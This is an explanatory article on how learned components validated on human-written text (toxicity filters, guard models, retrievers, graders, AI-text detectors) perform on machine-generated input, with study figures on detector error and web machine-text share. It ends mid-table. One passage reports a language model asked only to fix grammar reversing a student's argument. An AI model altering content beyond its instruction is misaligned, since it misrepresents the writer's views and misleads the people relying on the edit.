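# Machine-generated text as input to components validated on human data

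## What changes when a component's input is written by a machine

Many software systems contain learned components, which take an input and return a label, score or ranking. Examples include spam filters, search rankers and essay graders. Developers trained and tested many of these components on human-written text. Some of their input now comes from language models, and the old test results do not show whether the components still work on it.

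A classifier trained on reader comments that people have labelled as toxic or not may later be used to filter a chatbot's replies. In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested a similar case. They trained BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on comments from an online news platform, then applied it to text from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. They generated that text with two sets of prompts. The first contained sentences from the web, and the second came from a template asking for a controversial or offensive remark by a member of some profession in a heated conversation. Human annotators labelled GPT-3's output, and the researchers used those labels to compute the classifier's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of toxic texts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that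 are right. The F1 was 0.54 on the first set and 0.16 on the second.

Both F1 scores are poor for a filter, and the threefold difference between them came from the prompts alone, since the classifier and GPT-3 stayed the same. The scores don't measure how much performance the classifier lost going from human comments to GPT-3 output, because F1 also depends on how common toxic texts are and how hard they are to spot. Measuring that loss would require comments and model output of comparable difficulty.

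GPT-3 is the upstream service here, the AI system whose output becomes the component's input. The classifier did not change when its inputs did, so this problem differs from model collapse, the decline in quality that can follow when developers train new models on the output of older ones. A component that has never been trained on machine-generated text can fail on the first day it receives such text.

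### What a held-out test establishes

Components fall into roughly three kinds. A classifier returns a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Guard models, which label prompts or model outputs as safe or unsafe, are classifiers. A retriever takes a query and returns a ranking of documents. A scorer returns a number, such as a grade for an essay or a rating of a chatbot's answer. A scorer that learned from people's preferences between answers is called a reward model. The kinds overlap, because most classifiers compute a number and derive the label from it, and most retrievers sort by a number.

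Developers validate these components in much the same way. They split a labelled collection at random, train on one part and test on the other. Because the split is random, the two parts resemble each other in every respect, including ones nobody thought about. A good result therefore shows that the component does well on new inputs from the same source, labelled by the same rules. A component's validated range is the kinds of input on which somebody has measured its performance and found it acceptable. If a component does well in a test on news-site comments, those comments fall inside its validated range, but the test gives no evidence about how well it handles chatbot replies.

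People can easily use a component outside the range it was validated for without noticing. Perspective API is a toxicity scorer designed for online comments. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it for free since 2017. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it, and 61 of these used it to evaluate language models, mostly by scoring their output. The researchers want any successor to come with a statement of what it measures, under what conditions, and where it stops applying. Many users will soon need a replacement, because the service will run only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help them move elsewhere, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

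A held-out test also cannot show which rule a component has learned. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned their positions. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) all pass the held-out test.

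Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut: it works on test data from the original source and fails on data from elsewhere. In text, shortcuts tend to come from surface artifacts, which are properties such as fluency, length or formatting that correlate with a label but don't define it. Zheng and colleagues give a plausible example for the comment filter. On an internet forum, civil posts may be grammatical and abusive ones full of mistakes, so bad grammar becomes a usable sign of toxicity. A language model writes grammatically whether or not it is being civil, so a filter that relies on grammar would let its abuse through.

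The researchers also tested an extreme case. They had GPT-3 insert grammatical mistakes into the toxic comments in the training set and the harmless comments in the test set, which reversed the link between grammar and toxicity at test time. The classifier got about 6% of the test comments right, far worse than chance. The researchers had also flipped a quarter of the training labels to make grammar the more reliable cue, so the result shows that a classifier can prefer the shortcut, but not how often this happens.

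Source bias is a search ranker's tendency to place machine-generated passages above human passages with the same meaning. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) trace this bias partly to training data in which the relevant passages were also more fluent than the irrelevant ones.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or labels a component was tested on and those it encounters in use. Two forms of it call for different responses. If X is the input and Y is its correct label, P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) describes how the label depends on the input.

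*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), following an earlier review of the terminology, defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in P(X) and "pure covariate drift" for the case where P(Y|X) stays the same.

Zheng and colleagues treat the comment filter behind the chatbot as a case of covariate shift. They assume that one true rule for toxicity covers all text, whether a reader or GPT-3 wrote it, and that GPT-3 only writes a different mix of sentences. The shift would not harm a classifier that had learned this rule everywhere, but a real classifier learns an approximation, which is good on the kinds of text common in its training comments and may be bad on GPT-3's sentences.

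In concept shift, the labeling rule changes, so the same input deserves a different label. Reclaimed slurs are an example. Members of a group sometimes use among themselves a word that outsiders use against them, and a sensible moderator leaves such a comment alone. If a company's chatbot produced the identical sentence, the same moderator would probably call it abusive. Perspective cannot detect this difference because, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, it receives only the text and gives the same text the same score in every context.

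Which name fits depends on what counts as the input. If the component also received the speaker's identity, the person's sentence and the chatbot's sentence would be different inputs, and one stable rule could cover both. Hartmann and colleagues recommend roughly this, a successor that accepts the speaker, the target and the prior context alongside the text.

Under covariate shift, the old labelled examples are unrepresentative but still correct, so a developer can keep using them, whereas concept shift makes some of them wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any learned model because nothing the model learned from reflects the change, and concludes that correcting for it requires another round of learning, possibly with new labelled examples.

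Covariate shift and concept shift are hard to tell apart in practice because both can lower accuracy. Comparing P(Y|X) directly requires inputs that occur in both the old and the new data, and long texts almost never recur word for word. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) instead uses optimal transport to pair old inputs with new ones so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, then measures how the labels differ within the pairs. A simpler check is to have people label a sample of the machine text under the original labeling guidelines and note every place where the guidelines give an answer that no longer seems right.

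### Scores and thresholds

A threshold is the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. For example, a filter with a threshold of 0.7 blocks any input that scores 0.7 or higher. Developers choose a threshold that gives an acceptable balance of missed cases and false alarms on one set of inputs, but the balance may be different on another set.

Perspective's scores run from 0 to 1 and look like probabilities. Hartmann and colleagues explain that they do not correspond to how common toxicity is, how severe it is or how far annotators agree about it. Jigsaw normalised them against a dataset in which half the items were toxic. Few real streams look like that. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, collected 10,166 prompts that people had sent to an open-source chatbot, and about 7% were toxic. (A change in the proportions of the classes is a further kind of distribution shift, prior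 probability shift.)

At 0.7, the threshold its website recommended, 90.9% of the prompts Perspective flagged were toxic, but it caught only 2.7% of the toxic prompts. The researchers found that higher scores generally went with a higher chance of toxicity. When they treated everything below about 0.04 as harmless, a trial sample suggested that they missed only 1 toxic prompt in 48. But about 39% of prompts in the first batch scored above 0.04, so at the dataset's overall rate of toxicity, blocking everything above that threshold would stop four or five harmless prompts for each toxic one. The researchers used the threshold to decide which prompts people should review, and reported that no threshold separated toxic from harmless prompts well.

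People wrote the chatbot prompts that Perspective scored, so the case shows how a new source of text can affect a threshold, but not how machine authorship does. Perspective showed some of two faults on these prompts that an error rate doesn't distinguish. Scores can all shift up or down but keep their order, which a new threshold fixes, or they can lose their order, which no threshold can fix.

Toxic text in a long input can get past a filter regardless of the threshold. Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of an input, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits. Many comments fit within that limit, but a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs does not, and anything toxic after the limit goes unscored.

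### Error on a mixed stream

A component in service may receive human and machine text side by side. If p is the share of its inputs that a machine wrote, then

overall error = (1 − p) × error on human inputs + p × error on machine inputs.

In an invented example, a filter raises false alarms on 5% of harmless human texts and 20% of harmless machine texts, and the machine-generated share of harmless texts is p = 0.25. The overall false alarm rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.75%. Someone who watches only this rate sees a modest rise from 5% and misses the fourfold difference between human and machine texts. They can't work out the difference from the overall rate, because a 12.5% rate on machine texts with p = 0.5 would also give 8.75%. The overall rate also rises with p, even if the component and the upstream service stay the same, and the original filter's overall rate reaches 12.5% at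 p = 0.5.

The false alarm rate is calculated over harmless inputs only, so p in that calculation has to be the machine-written share of harmless inputs. For the miss rate, p is the machine-written share of harmful inputs, which may be quite different.

So far the machine text has been the harder kind. It need not be. Error may rise on it, fall on it, or move from one class to another, and Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found the last of these on a large scale. They trained ten detectors to separate true news stories from false ones. The false stories came from people and from ChatGPT, and the true stories came from people only. Then they tested the detectors on true stories that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The accuracies of two of the detectors, on a set of celebrity news, were:

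| Kind of story | RoBERTa-Large | DeBERTa-Large |
|---|---|---|
| True, human-written | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| False, human-written | 78.0% | 67.6% |
| False, machine-written | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| True, machine-paraphrased | 24.2% | 38.4% |

The detectors classified false stories more accurately when a machine had written them and true stories far less accurately, and all ten showed this pattern. The training data explain much of it, because every machine-written story in them was false, so treating machine-sounding text as false worked well in training. The detectors are therefore not a clean example of a component trained only on human text. RoBERTa-Large's overall accuracy was 84.9%, but its test set contained no machine-paraphrased true stories. Applying the formula to its two rates for true stories, with p = 0.25, gives about 33% of true stories flagged as false, compared with 19% if people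 had written them all.

A component trained on human text sometimes works well enough on machine-written input, but a good average over several upstream models can hide a weak result on one of them. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) used a classifier, fine-tuned on fiction by human authors, to label how sentences in AI-written stories present space. The researchers first checked it against 600 AI-written sentences that they had labelled by hand, and its overall results were good enough for them to keep using it. It did worse on text from one upstream model, Mistral 3.2, especially in German, where it reached only 62.7%. Mistral 3.2 had produced text unlike the well-formed prose of the training set, and the classifier tended to give such text a spatial label when it described no space.

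## Finding where machine-generated text enters and how much of it there is

The error formula for a mixed stream requires p, the share of inputs that a machine wrote. Inputs usually arrive as text with no record of who wrote them. Checking each of the component's input fields separately helps, because a model may write all of one field and none of another.

### Listing the inputs

The list should include every field the component reads, including those that other software fills in. For each field, the developer notes who or what writes the text and whether a model drafts, edits, translates or summarises it on the way. If a model does, the entry should also give its name, its task and the date it started. Here is an inventory for an invented component that ranks customer complaints by urgency:

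| Field | Who or what writes it | What a model does on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint in English | Customer | Unknown; some customers may use a chatbot to draft or polish it |
| Complaint in another language | Customer | Translates it into English |
| Notes of a phone call | Summarising software | Transcribes the call, then summarises it |
| Product description | Seller | Drafts it, if the seller uses the marketplace's writing tool |
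| Order status | Database | Nothing; the text comes from fixed templates |

The call notes are the easiest case because a model has written all of them since the company switched on the summariser. Translated complaints are easy to overlook because a customer wrote each one, but the component receives the machine translator's wording. The order status comes from a computer, but it doesn't count as machine-generated text because no language model wrote it. A search engine needs an entry for its query box as well as its documents, because AI agents now send queries.

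### Three ways to establish the source

Provenance records log how a text was produced. A company that runs the model itself can store the model's name and version, the prompt and the time with every output. It can then find p, the share of machine-generated text, for that field by counting. But the records cover only the company's own systems. If a customer pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot, the complaint form records only that a customer submitted it.

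For fields like this, the developer can draw a random sample of inputs and ask the authors how they wrote them. Authors know things that the text may not reveal, such as whether they rewrote a chatbot's first draft, but many don't volunteer this information. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites research showing that authors rarely acknowledge AI help, although their vocabulary has shifted far more than the acknowledged use would explain. Job and university applicants have even more reason not to disclose it. The share of authors who admit to using a model is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

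A detector is a classifier that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Some detectors learn from labelled examples of human and machine text. Others rely on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model, because models tend to write more predictable text than people do. Detectors don't require anyone's cooperation and can process millions of texts. However, a detector is a learned component validated on a limited range of texts, and its error rate outside that range is unpredictable.

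Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. They chose this period because almost nobody was using AI to write, so every flag was a false positive. The detectors, used as released, had false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Human editing, which changed the wording but not the author or the content, raised the rates of some detectors and lowered those of others. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the original manuscripts and 31.6% of the edited ones, while MAGE flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited ones.

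The three methods work best together. A developer can use records wherever they exist, ask authors about a sample of the remaining text, and run a detector only where a large count is needed. The records also supply machine text of known origin from the company's own stream, which helps in checking the detector.

### Correcting a detector's count

A detector's raw count includes false alarms and leaves out the machine texts it missed. The true positive rate is the share of machine texts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags. Together they determine the flagged rate:

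flagged rate = share × true positive rate + (1 − share) × false positive rate

Solving for the machine-written share gives

share = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. Suppose a detector flags 30% of the complaints in the invented example, with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05. The estimated share of machine-generated complaints is (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 29.4%. This is close to the raw 30% only because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. If the false positive rate is really 0.10, the share is 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%.

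The same mistake matters more when there is little machine text to find. If the detector flags 12% of the complaints, a false positive rate of 0.05 gives an estimated share of 8.2%, and a rate of 0.10 gives 2.5%.

The correction fixes the count but does not identify which flags are wrong. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026), a study of machine-written websites, gives an example in which 5% of sites are mostly machine-written. The detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the other sites, so roughly one in six flagged sites is a false alarm.

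Many researchers measure the false positive rate on text from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, used research papers from 2020 to 2022. They also assumed that their detector missed essentially no machine-generated text, which simplifies the formula but makes the estimate too low if the detector does miss some. In the complaints example, this assumption would lower the estimate from 29.4% to 26.3%.

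Both rates also depend on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on an institution's essays from before ChatGPT. The detectors' false positive rates were low when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. When the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" label and accepted less confident results, its false positive rate on essays rose about tenfold. A developer therefore has to measure the error rates with the same labels and threshold it uses for the count.

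Small test sets make the corrected share uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a different kind of classifier, one that finds similar pairs of items in reviews of scientific papers. The classifier had caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 9%. To get a margin of error, the researchers resampled the papers and redrew both error rates 10,000 times, applied the formula each time, and measured the spread of the results. When the flagged rate fell below the false positive rate, the formula produced a negative share, which they set to zero. Their method still assumes that the error rates are the same across the whole collection.

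### How much of the web is machine-generated

Developers of components that read web pages can start from public estimates. The broadest is in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026). Visokay, Pan and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web made between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives public pages. They estimate that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that a model had written or edited (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

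The researchers ran an open Pangram model, trained on labelled examples, on every page, and Binoculars, a perplexity-based detector, only on pages containing English. They treated the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as a control, assuming that almost every flag in them was a false positive. This let them measure the false positive rate on real web pages, broken down by language, length, type of site and the site's place in the network of links. They measured the true positive rate on collections of known machine-generated text. They then used a statistical model to combine the detector results with these error rates, estimate the machine-generated share for each kind of page and weight the estimates to match the whole archive.

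The control snapshots made a large difference. The researchers had set the threshold of Pangram's open model to flag 1% of human text in standard test collections, but the model flagged 4.5% of English control pages and 28.5% of control pages that mixed English with another language. The flags clustered within sites, which suggests that page templates triggered some of them. The researchers also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 control pages, and it flagged two. Neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged, which supports treating those flags as errors.

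The estimate is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. When the researchers fitted their model to the web pages, Binoculars had a true positive rate about equal to its false positive rate. Its flags therefore carry almost no information about these pages, and the estimate depends mainly on the Pangram model. That model caught only 36.3% of the machine text in the non-English test collection, so the non-English figures are particularly uncertain. The data also can't fully separate a change in the detector's sensitivity after 2021 from a change in the amount of machine text, so the researchers assumed that any change in sensitivity was fairly small.

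The estimated share varied widely between sites. It was 29.5% on .com pages, 6.1% on .edu pages and 5.8% on .gov pages. It was 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages with no English. The most heavily linked sites, such as Wikimedia's, had a share of 11.6%, compared with 27.5% for the least linked, which include many small businesses and personal sites. A component that reads government pages therefore has a very different value of p from one that reads small shops' websites. The estimate excludes pages behind logins and pages with less than 500 characters of text, and it doesn't cover individual posts or comments separately.

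Other measurements use different definitions. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled English pages from Common Crawl. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite, counted newly published articles. He, Govindan and colleagues classified whole sites. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) counted how many more abstracts contained words such as "enhance" and "insight" than in 2022, without using a detector.

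| Measurement | What it covers | What counts as machine-generated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Archived pages in all languages, August 2026 | Text that a model wrote or edited | About 24%, corrected |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Archived English pages, July 2026 | A score of at least 0.2 out of 1 from the open Pangram model | 10%, uncorrected |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | Articles that are mostly AI-written, averaged over three detectors | 49.9% |
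| He, Govindan and colleagues | Sites archived January to July 2026 with at least 15 pages of English prose | Sites whose prose is mostly machine-written; human text that a model polished does not count | 20.9%, a lower bound |
| *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* | Abstracts in civil and environmental engineering, 2025 | Extra use of marker words compared with 2022 | 26.9% |

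Pew's 10% is about a third of the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English pages, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector. Correcting for the detector's errors raises Pew's figure only to about 13%. This correction uses the roughly 1% of pages from before ChatGPT that Pew found the detector flagged, and the true positive rate of roughly 72% that Visokay and colleagues measured on one English test collection. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in thresholds and in the text the detector received. Pew used the whole body text of each page, which can include menus and footers, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped short pages.

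The share is higher among pages published since ChatGPT. Pew found signs of AI writing on 35% of them, though only 10% to 15% of the pages in its samples carried a publication date. Graphite's figure for new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while the share across the whole archive has kept rising. A steady share of new articles can raise the archive's share as new pages are added to old ones, but it would not by itself make that share rise faster, so the share may be changing differently on other kinds of page, or the detectors' errors may be changing. Graphite measured how often its detectors miss AI text using only articles that models had written from scratch, not drafts that people had then edited.

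In the site-level study, He, Govindan and colleagues also used Binoculars, but made it more accurate by keeping only pages with enough continuous prose and combining the scores of 15 pages per site. On test sites they had built or collected, scoring a single page missed 15.2% of the mostly machine-written sites. Scoring 15 pages missed only 1.5%, and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites. Binoculars often misses text from the newest models, so the 20.9% is a lower bound. The same approach could work wherever one author or account sends many inputs.

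### Why the false positive rate drifts

The correction assumes that the detector mislabels today's human text at the same rate as the human text used to test it. Text from before ChatGPT is almost certainly human, but people's writing changes over time. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) measured this effect in *Hitting a Moving Target*, using scientific abstracts from 2010 to 2020. They trained a detector on human abstracts from 2010 and machine rewrites of them, then tested it on sentences from later years. It mislabelled 14.1% of human sentences from 2010 as machine-generated, and 26.6% of those from 2020.

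Correcting the 2020 count with the 2010 false positive rate and a true positive rate of 0.90 would have given a machine-written share of about 16% for abstracts that people wrote. A widely used method that estimates the share from word frequencies did about as badly, attributing 15.1% of the 2020 sentences to AI.

Ren and colleagues then trained detectors on text from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025. These detectors estimated a rise in AI use more than three times as large as the rise estimated by a second method, which also learns from unlabelled text from the year being tested. The smaller rise is probably closer to the truth, because the second method had stayed stable in the 2010 to 2020 test and its 2025 estimate was similar to that of Pangram's commercial detector. But nobody knows the true share for 2025, and the second method, though it copes better with changes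 in human writing, is worse at detecting machine text.

The drift since 2022 may be faster than in that test, because people now read a lot of machine text and may pick up its habits. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* points out that if AI-typical words have entered everyday speech, a paper can contain them even if no model was used to write it. The drift is hard to measure directly because doing so requires recent text that certainly came from people. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) notes that detecting AI text does not show whether human language is changing.

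Lists of marker words are especially unreliable over time. According to *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), "delve" was nearly absent from papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025, as developers updated their models and the public learned to recognise the word. A count based on "delve" would have fallen in 2025 even if authors had used models more.

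Unfamiliar topics cause false positives as well. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on nine of the ten kinds of text in a large collection and tested it on the tenth, doing this for each kind in turn. The detector confidently labelled most of the human text from the unfamiliar kind as machine-written. In another experiment, a detector trained on peer reviews caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews but only 3.4% of the machine-written text in a mixed collection, with 1% of human texts flagged in each case. The models that wrote the machine text also differed between the two collections, so topic explains only part of the drop. Training on several collections together helped, but the detectors still did far worse on new collections than on familiar ones.

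Technical vocabulary may be one cause. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors give higher AI scores to texts with more long technical words, so a detector that works on general complaints might raise more false alarms on complaints about medical equipment.

The best remedy is to measure the detector's false positive rate on recent human text about the same topics as the component's inputs. Ren and colleagues know of no way to get such text except by paying people to write it, and they warn that paid writing also differs from ordinary writing. A cheaper option is to calculate the share of machine-generated text under several plausible false positive rates and see whether the decision changes. For the hypothetical filter in the mixed-stream example, raising the machine share of harmless texts from 25% to 29.4% would raise the overall false alarm rate only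 from 8.75% to 9.4%. Unless the developer's limit on false alarms lies between those two rates, a more exact estimate of the share would not change the decision.

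## Measuring how machine-generated text differs from human text

Machine-generated text may differ in several ways from the human text in a component's validated range. It may express the same thing in other words and with other formatting. The model may also have added, dropped or softened content. A collection of machine texts may have less spread, meaning that the texts resemble one another more than human texts do. Each difference needs its own measurement, because a component that ignores style can still fail when a fact it relies on is missing. Knowing how much of the input is machine-generated does not show how large any of these differences is.

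The human and machine-generated samples should match in everything except authorship. Human complaints from 2021 and machine-polished complaints from 2026, for example, also differ in products and prices. Drawing both samples from the same input field, months and topics removes much of this problem.

### Wording and format

A developer can measure most differences in wording and format by counting:

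| Property | Simple measure |
|---|---|
| Predictability | Perplexity under one fixed language model |
| Vocabulary | Number of distinct words in samples of equal size |
| Rare or favoured words | Rate of each word per million, compared between the samples |
| Sentence rhythm | Average and standard deviation of sentence length |
| Formatting | List items, headings and bold phrases per 1,000 words |
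| Typographic characters | Long dashes, curly quotation marks and unusual spaces per 1,000 characters |

Perplexity is the only one that requires a model. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each token, given the ones before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

A text's perplexity would be 10 if the scoring model gave every token a probability of 1/10, and 2 if it gave every token 1/2. Machine text usually has lower perplexity than human text, and some researchers also use this difference to explain why search rankers favour machine text. Perplexity depends on the scoring model and the type of text, so only values from the same model on similar texts are comparable. For example, a refund notice that a person wrote from a standard form may have lower perplexity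 than a chatbot's poem.

Comparing vocabulary requires samples of equal size, because the proportion of distinct words falls as a text gets longer. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared two collections of about 8 million words each and found 46,260 distinct words in the machine-written one and 122,758 in the human one. The machine text also repeated more phrases, with 69% of its four-word phrases distinct, compared with 89% in the human text. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) cites research in which two OpenAI models used words such as "tapestry" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people did. It also cites findings that models use more nouns formed from verbs, such as "operation", and more clauses built on "-ing" forms.

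Average sentence length is easy to compute but can hide differences in rhythm. Five sentences of 20 words can have the same average as a mix of very short and very long ones, so the table includes the standard deviation. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) had models write opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles. Sentences from models released in 2023 averaged 18 to 20 tokens, and those from newer models averaged 22 to 29. The newer models often added a clause to the end of a sentence, such as "killing all on board".

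Formatting can be a strong sign that text is machine-generated. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that machine-written peer reviews often contain bold labels of two or three words followed by a colon. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that model paraphrases of scientific texts had more commas and fewer brackets than the originals. Software can also add or remove these features, as when a word processor inserts curly quotation marks or a web form deletes bold type. The developer should therefore measure them on the exact text that reaches the component.

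The signs that distinguish machine-generated text from human text change as new models are released. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from several companies rewrite 2,000 scientific abstracts from 2022, and tracked word use in real abstracts up to early 2026. In the real abstracts, the word "together" became much rarer and then rapidly more common, probably because older models avoid it and newer ones favour it. The newer models' rewrites also shared more words with the originals. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a study of Japanese texts in which the style of OpenAI's o1 was closer to human writing than that of the earlier GPT-4o.

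### Content

To compare content, a developer can list the facts in each text, such as names, dates, amounts and symptoms, and count those that a model added, dropped or changed. People can also label the position each text takes and count expressions of doubt or opinion, such as "perhaps" and "I think". *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* cites evidence that human writers use more of these expressions than models do. If a model does the listing or labelling, somebody has to check its work on both human and machine-generated text, because its accuracy may also differ between the two.

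Gude and colleagues found that newer models avoided names, dates and measurements in their news paragraphs. The models had received only a headline and the first three words of each article, so they had few facts to report. A summariser that receives a whole document might behave differently. But even rewriting can remove details. The paraphrases in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* often lost dates from the originals.

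Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, examined changes in meaning in three ways. In the first, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, could use a chatbot. Of these, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with it, and the researchers classed the other 27 as heavy users. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a chatbot. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

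The participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the comparison between heavy users and the control group is not randomised. People without a firm opinion may be more inclined to let a chatbot write the essay. Comparing all 55 participants in one group with all 45 in the other would have kept the benefit of random assignment.

The second study avoids this problem by giving models and people the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received an expert's comments and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five instructions. They converted each version into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions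 moved them further and in roughly the same direction. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%.

Some edits reversed the writer's argument. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps" America was not ready for them. When asked to revise for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and dropped "perhaps".

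The researchers conclude that models change meaning even when asked for small edits, but this depends on the instructions. Their prompt for "minimal" edits was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which invites a full rewrite. The grammar prompt was a fairer test. Without the expert's comments, grammar edits moved the essays only 0.010 to 0.013 on one embedding scale. With the comments, Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved them about three times as far. Many of the comments concerned claims and evidence, so following them would be expected to change the content. Embeddings also respond to style, so these shifts don't measure meaning alone. Developers therefore need to know what instruction the upstream service gives its model, since asking it to fix grammar and asking it to improve a text can produce very different inputs.

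The third study used peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference. Pangram, the company that makes the detector, had labelled 15,899 of the conference's reviews, or 21%, as fully machine-written. It had found no such reviews in a control set from 2022, according to Emi. But that control set predates ChatGPT, so it can't show how often the detector mislabels human reviews that a model polished. Other detectors often make this mistake, according to research cited in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

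Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that had each received one fully human review and one fully machine-written review. The machine reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, and the human reviews 4.13. Their abstract gives the gap as "a full point", but these averages differ by only 0.3. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), which describes Pangram's charts, gives nearly the same averages. It also reports a whole-point gap, but for a different comparison, in which AI reviews scored fully human-written papers about a point higher than fully AI-generated ones.

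Machine reviews were also 136% more likely than human reviews to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability, while human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity. GPT-4o did this labelling as well.

Pairing reviews by paper removes differences between papers but not between reviewers, and reviewers who have a model write the whole review may be more lenient or less careful to begin with. Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference. They assigned some papers and reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a rule that allowed using models to help understand papers and polish text. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, and reviews under the looser rule were 5.5% to 7% longer. In a survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, which would have narrowed any difference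 between the groups. The looser rule also forbade asking a model to judge a paper, so the result is weak evidence about fully machine-written reviews.

Whether machine reviewers score papers higher or lower than human reviewers depends on the upstream model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B rated papers from three conferences 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 rated them about half a point lower at two of those conferences.

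### Notes by AI scribes and doctors

An AI scribe records a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note. Such notes are useful for comparing content because a good note has to contain certain facts. Van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient scribe in general practice*, observed 12 Dutch general practitioners during 264 consultations without a scribe and 271 after the scribe's introduction. They counted the words in each section of the note and the relevant clinical items in the note. In the table, a ratio above 1 means a higher value in the scribe period.

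| Part of the note | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words: patient's account | 1.15 | 1.04–1.27 |
| Words: examination | 0.87 | 0.73–1.04 |
| Words: assessment | 1.19 | 1.01–1.40 |
| Words: plan | 1.57 | 1.41–1.75 |
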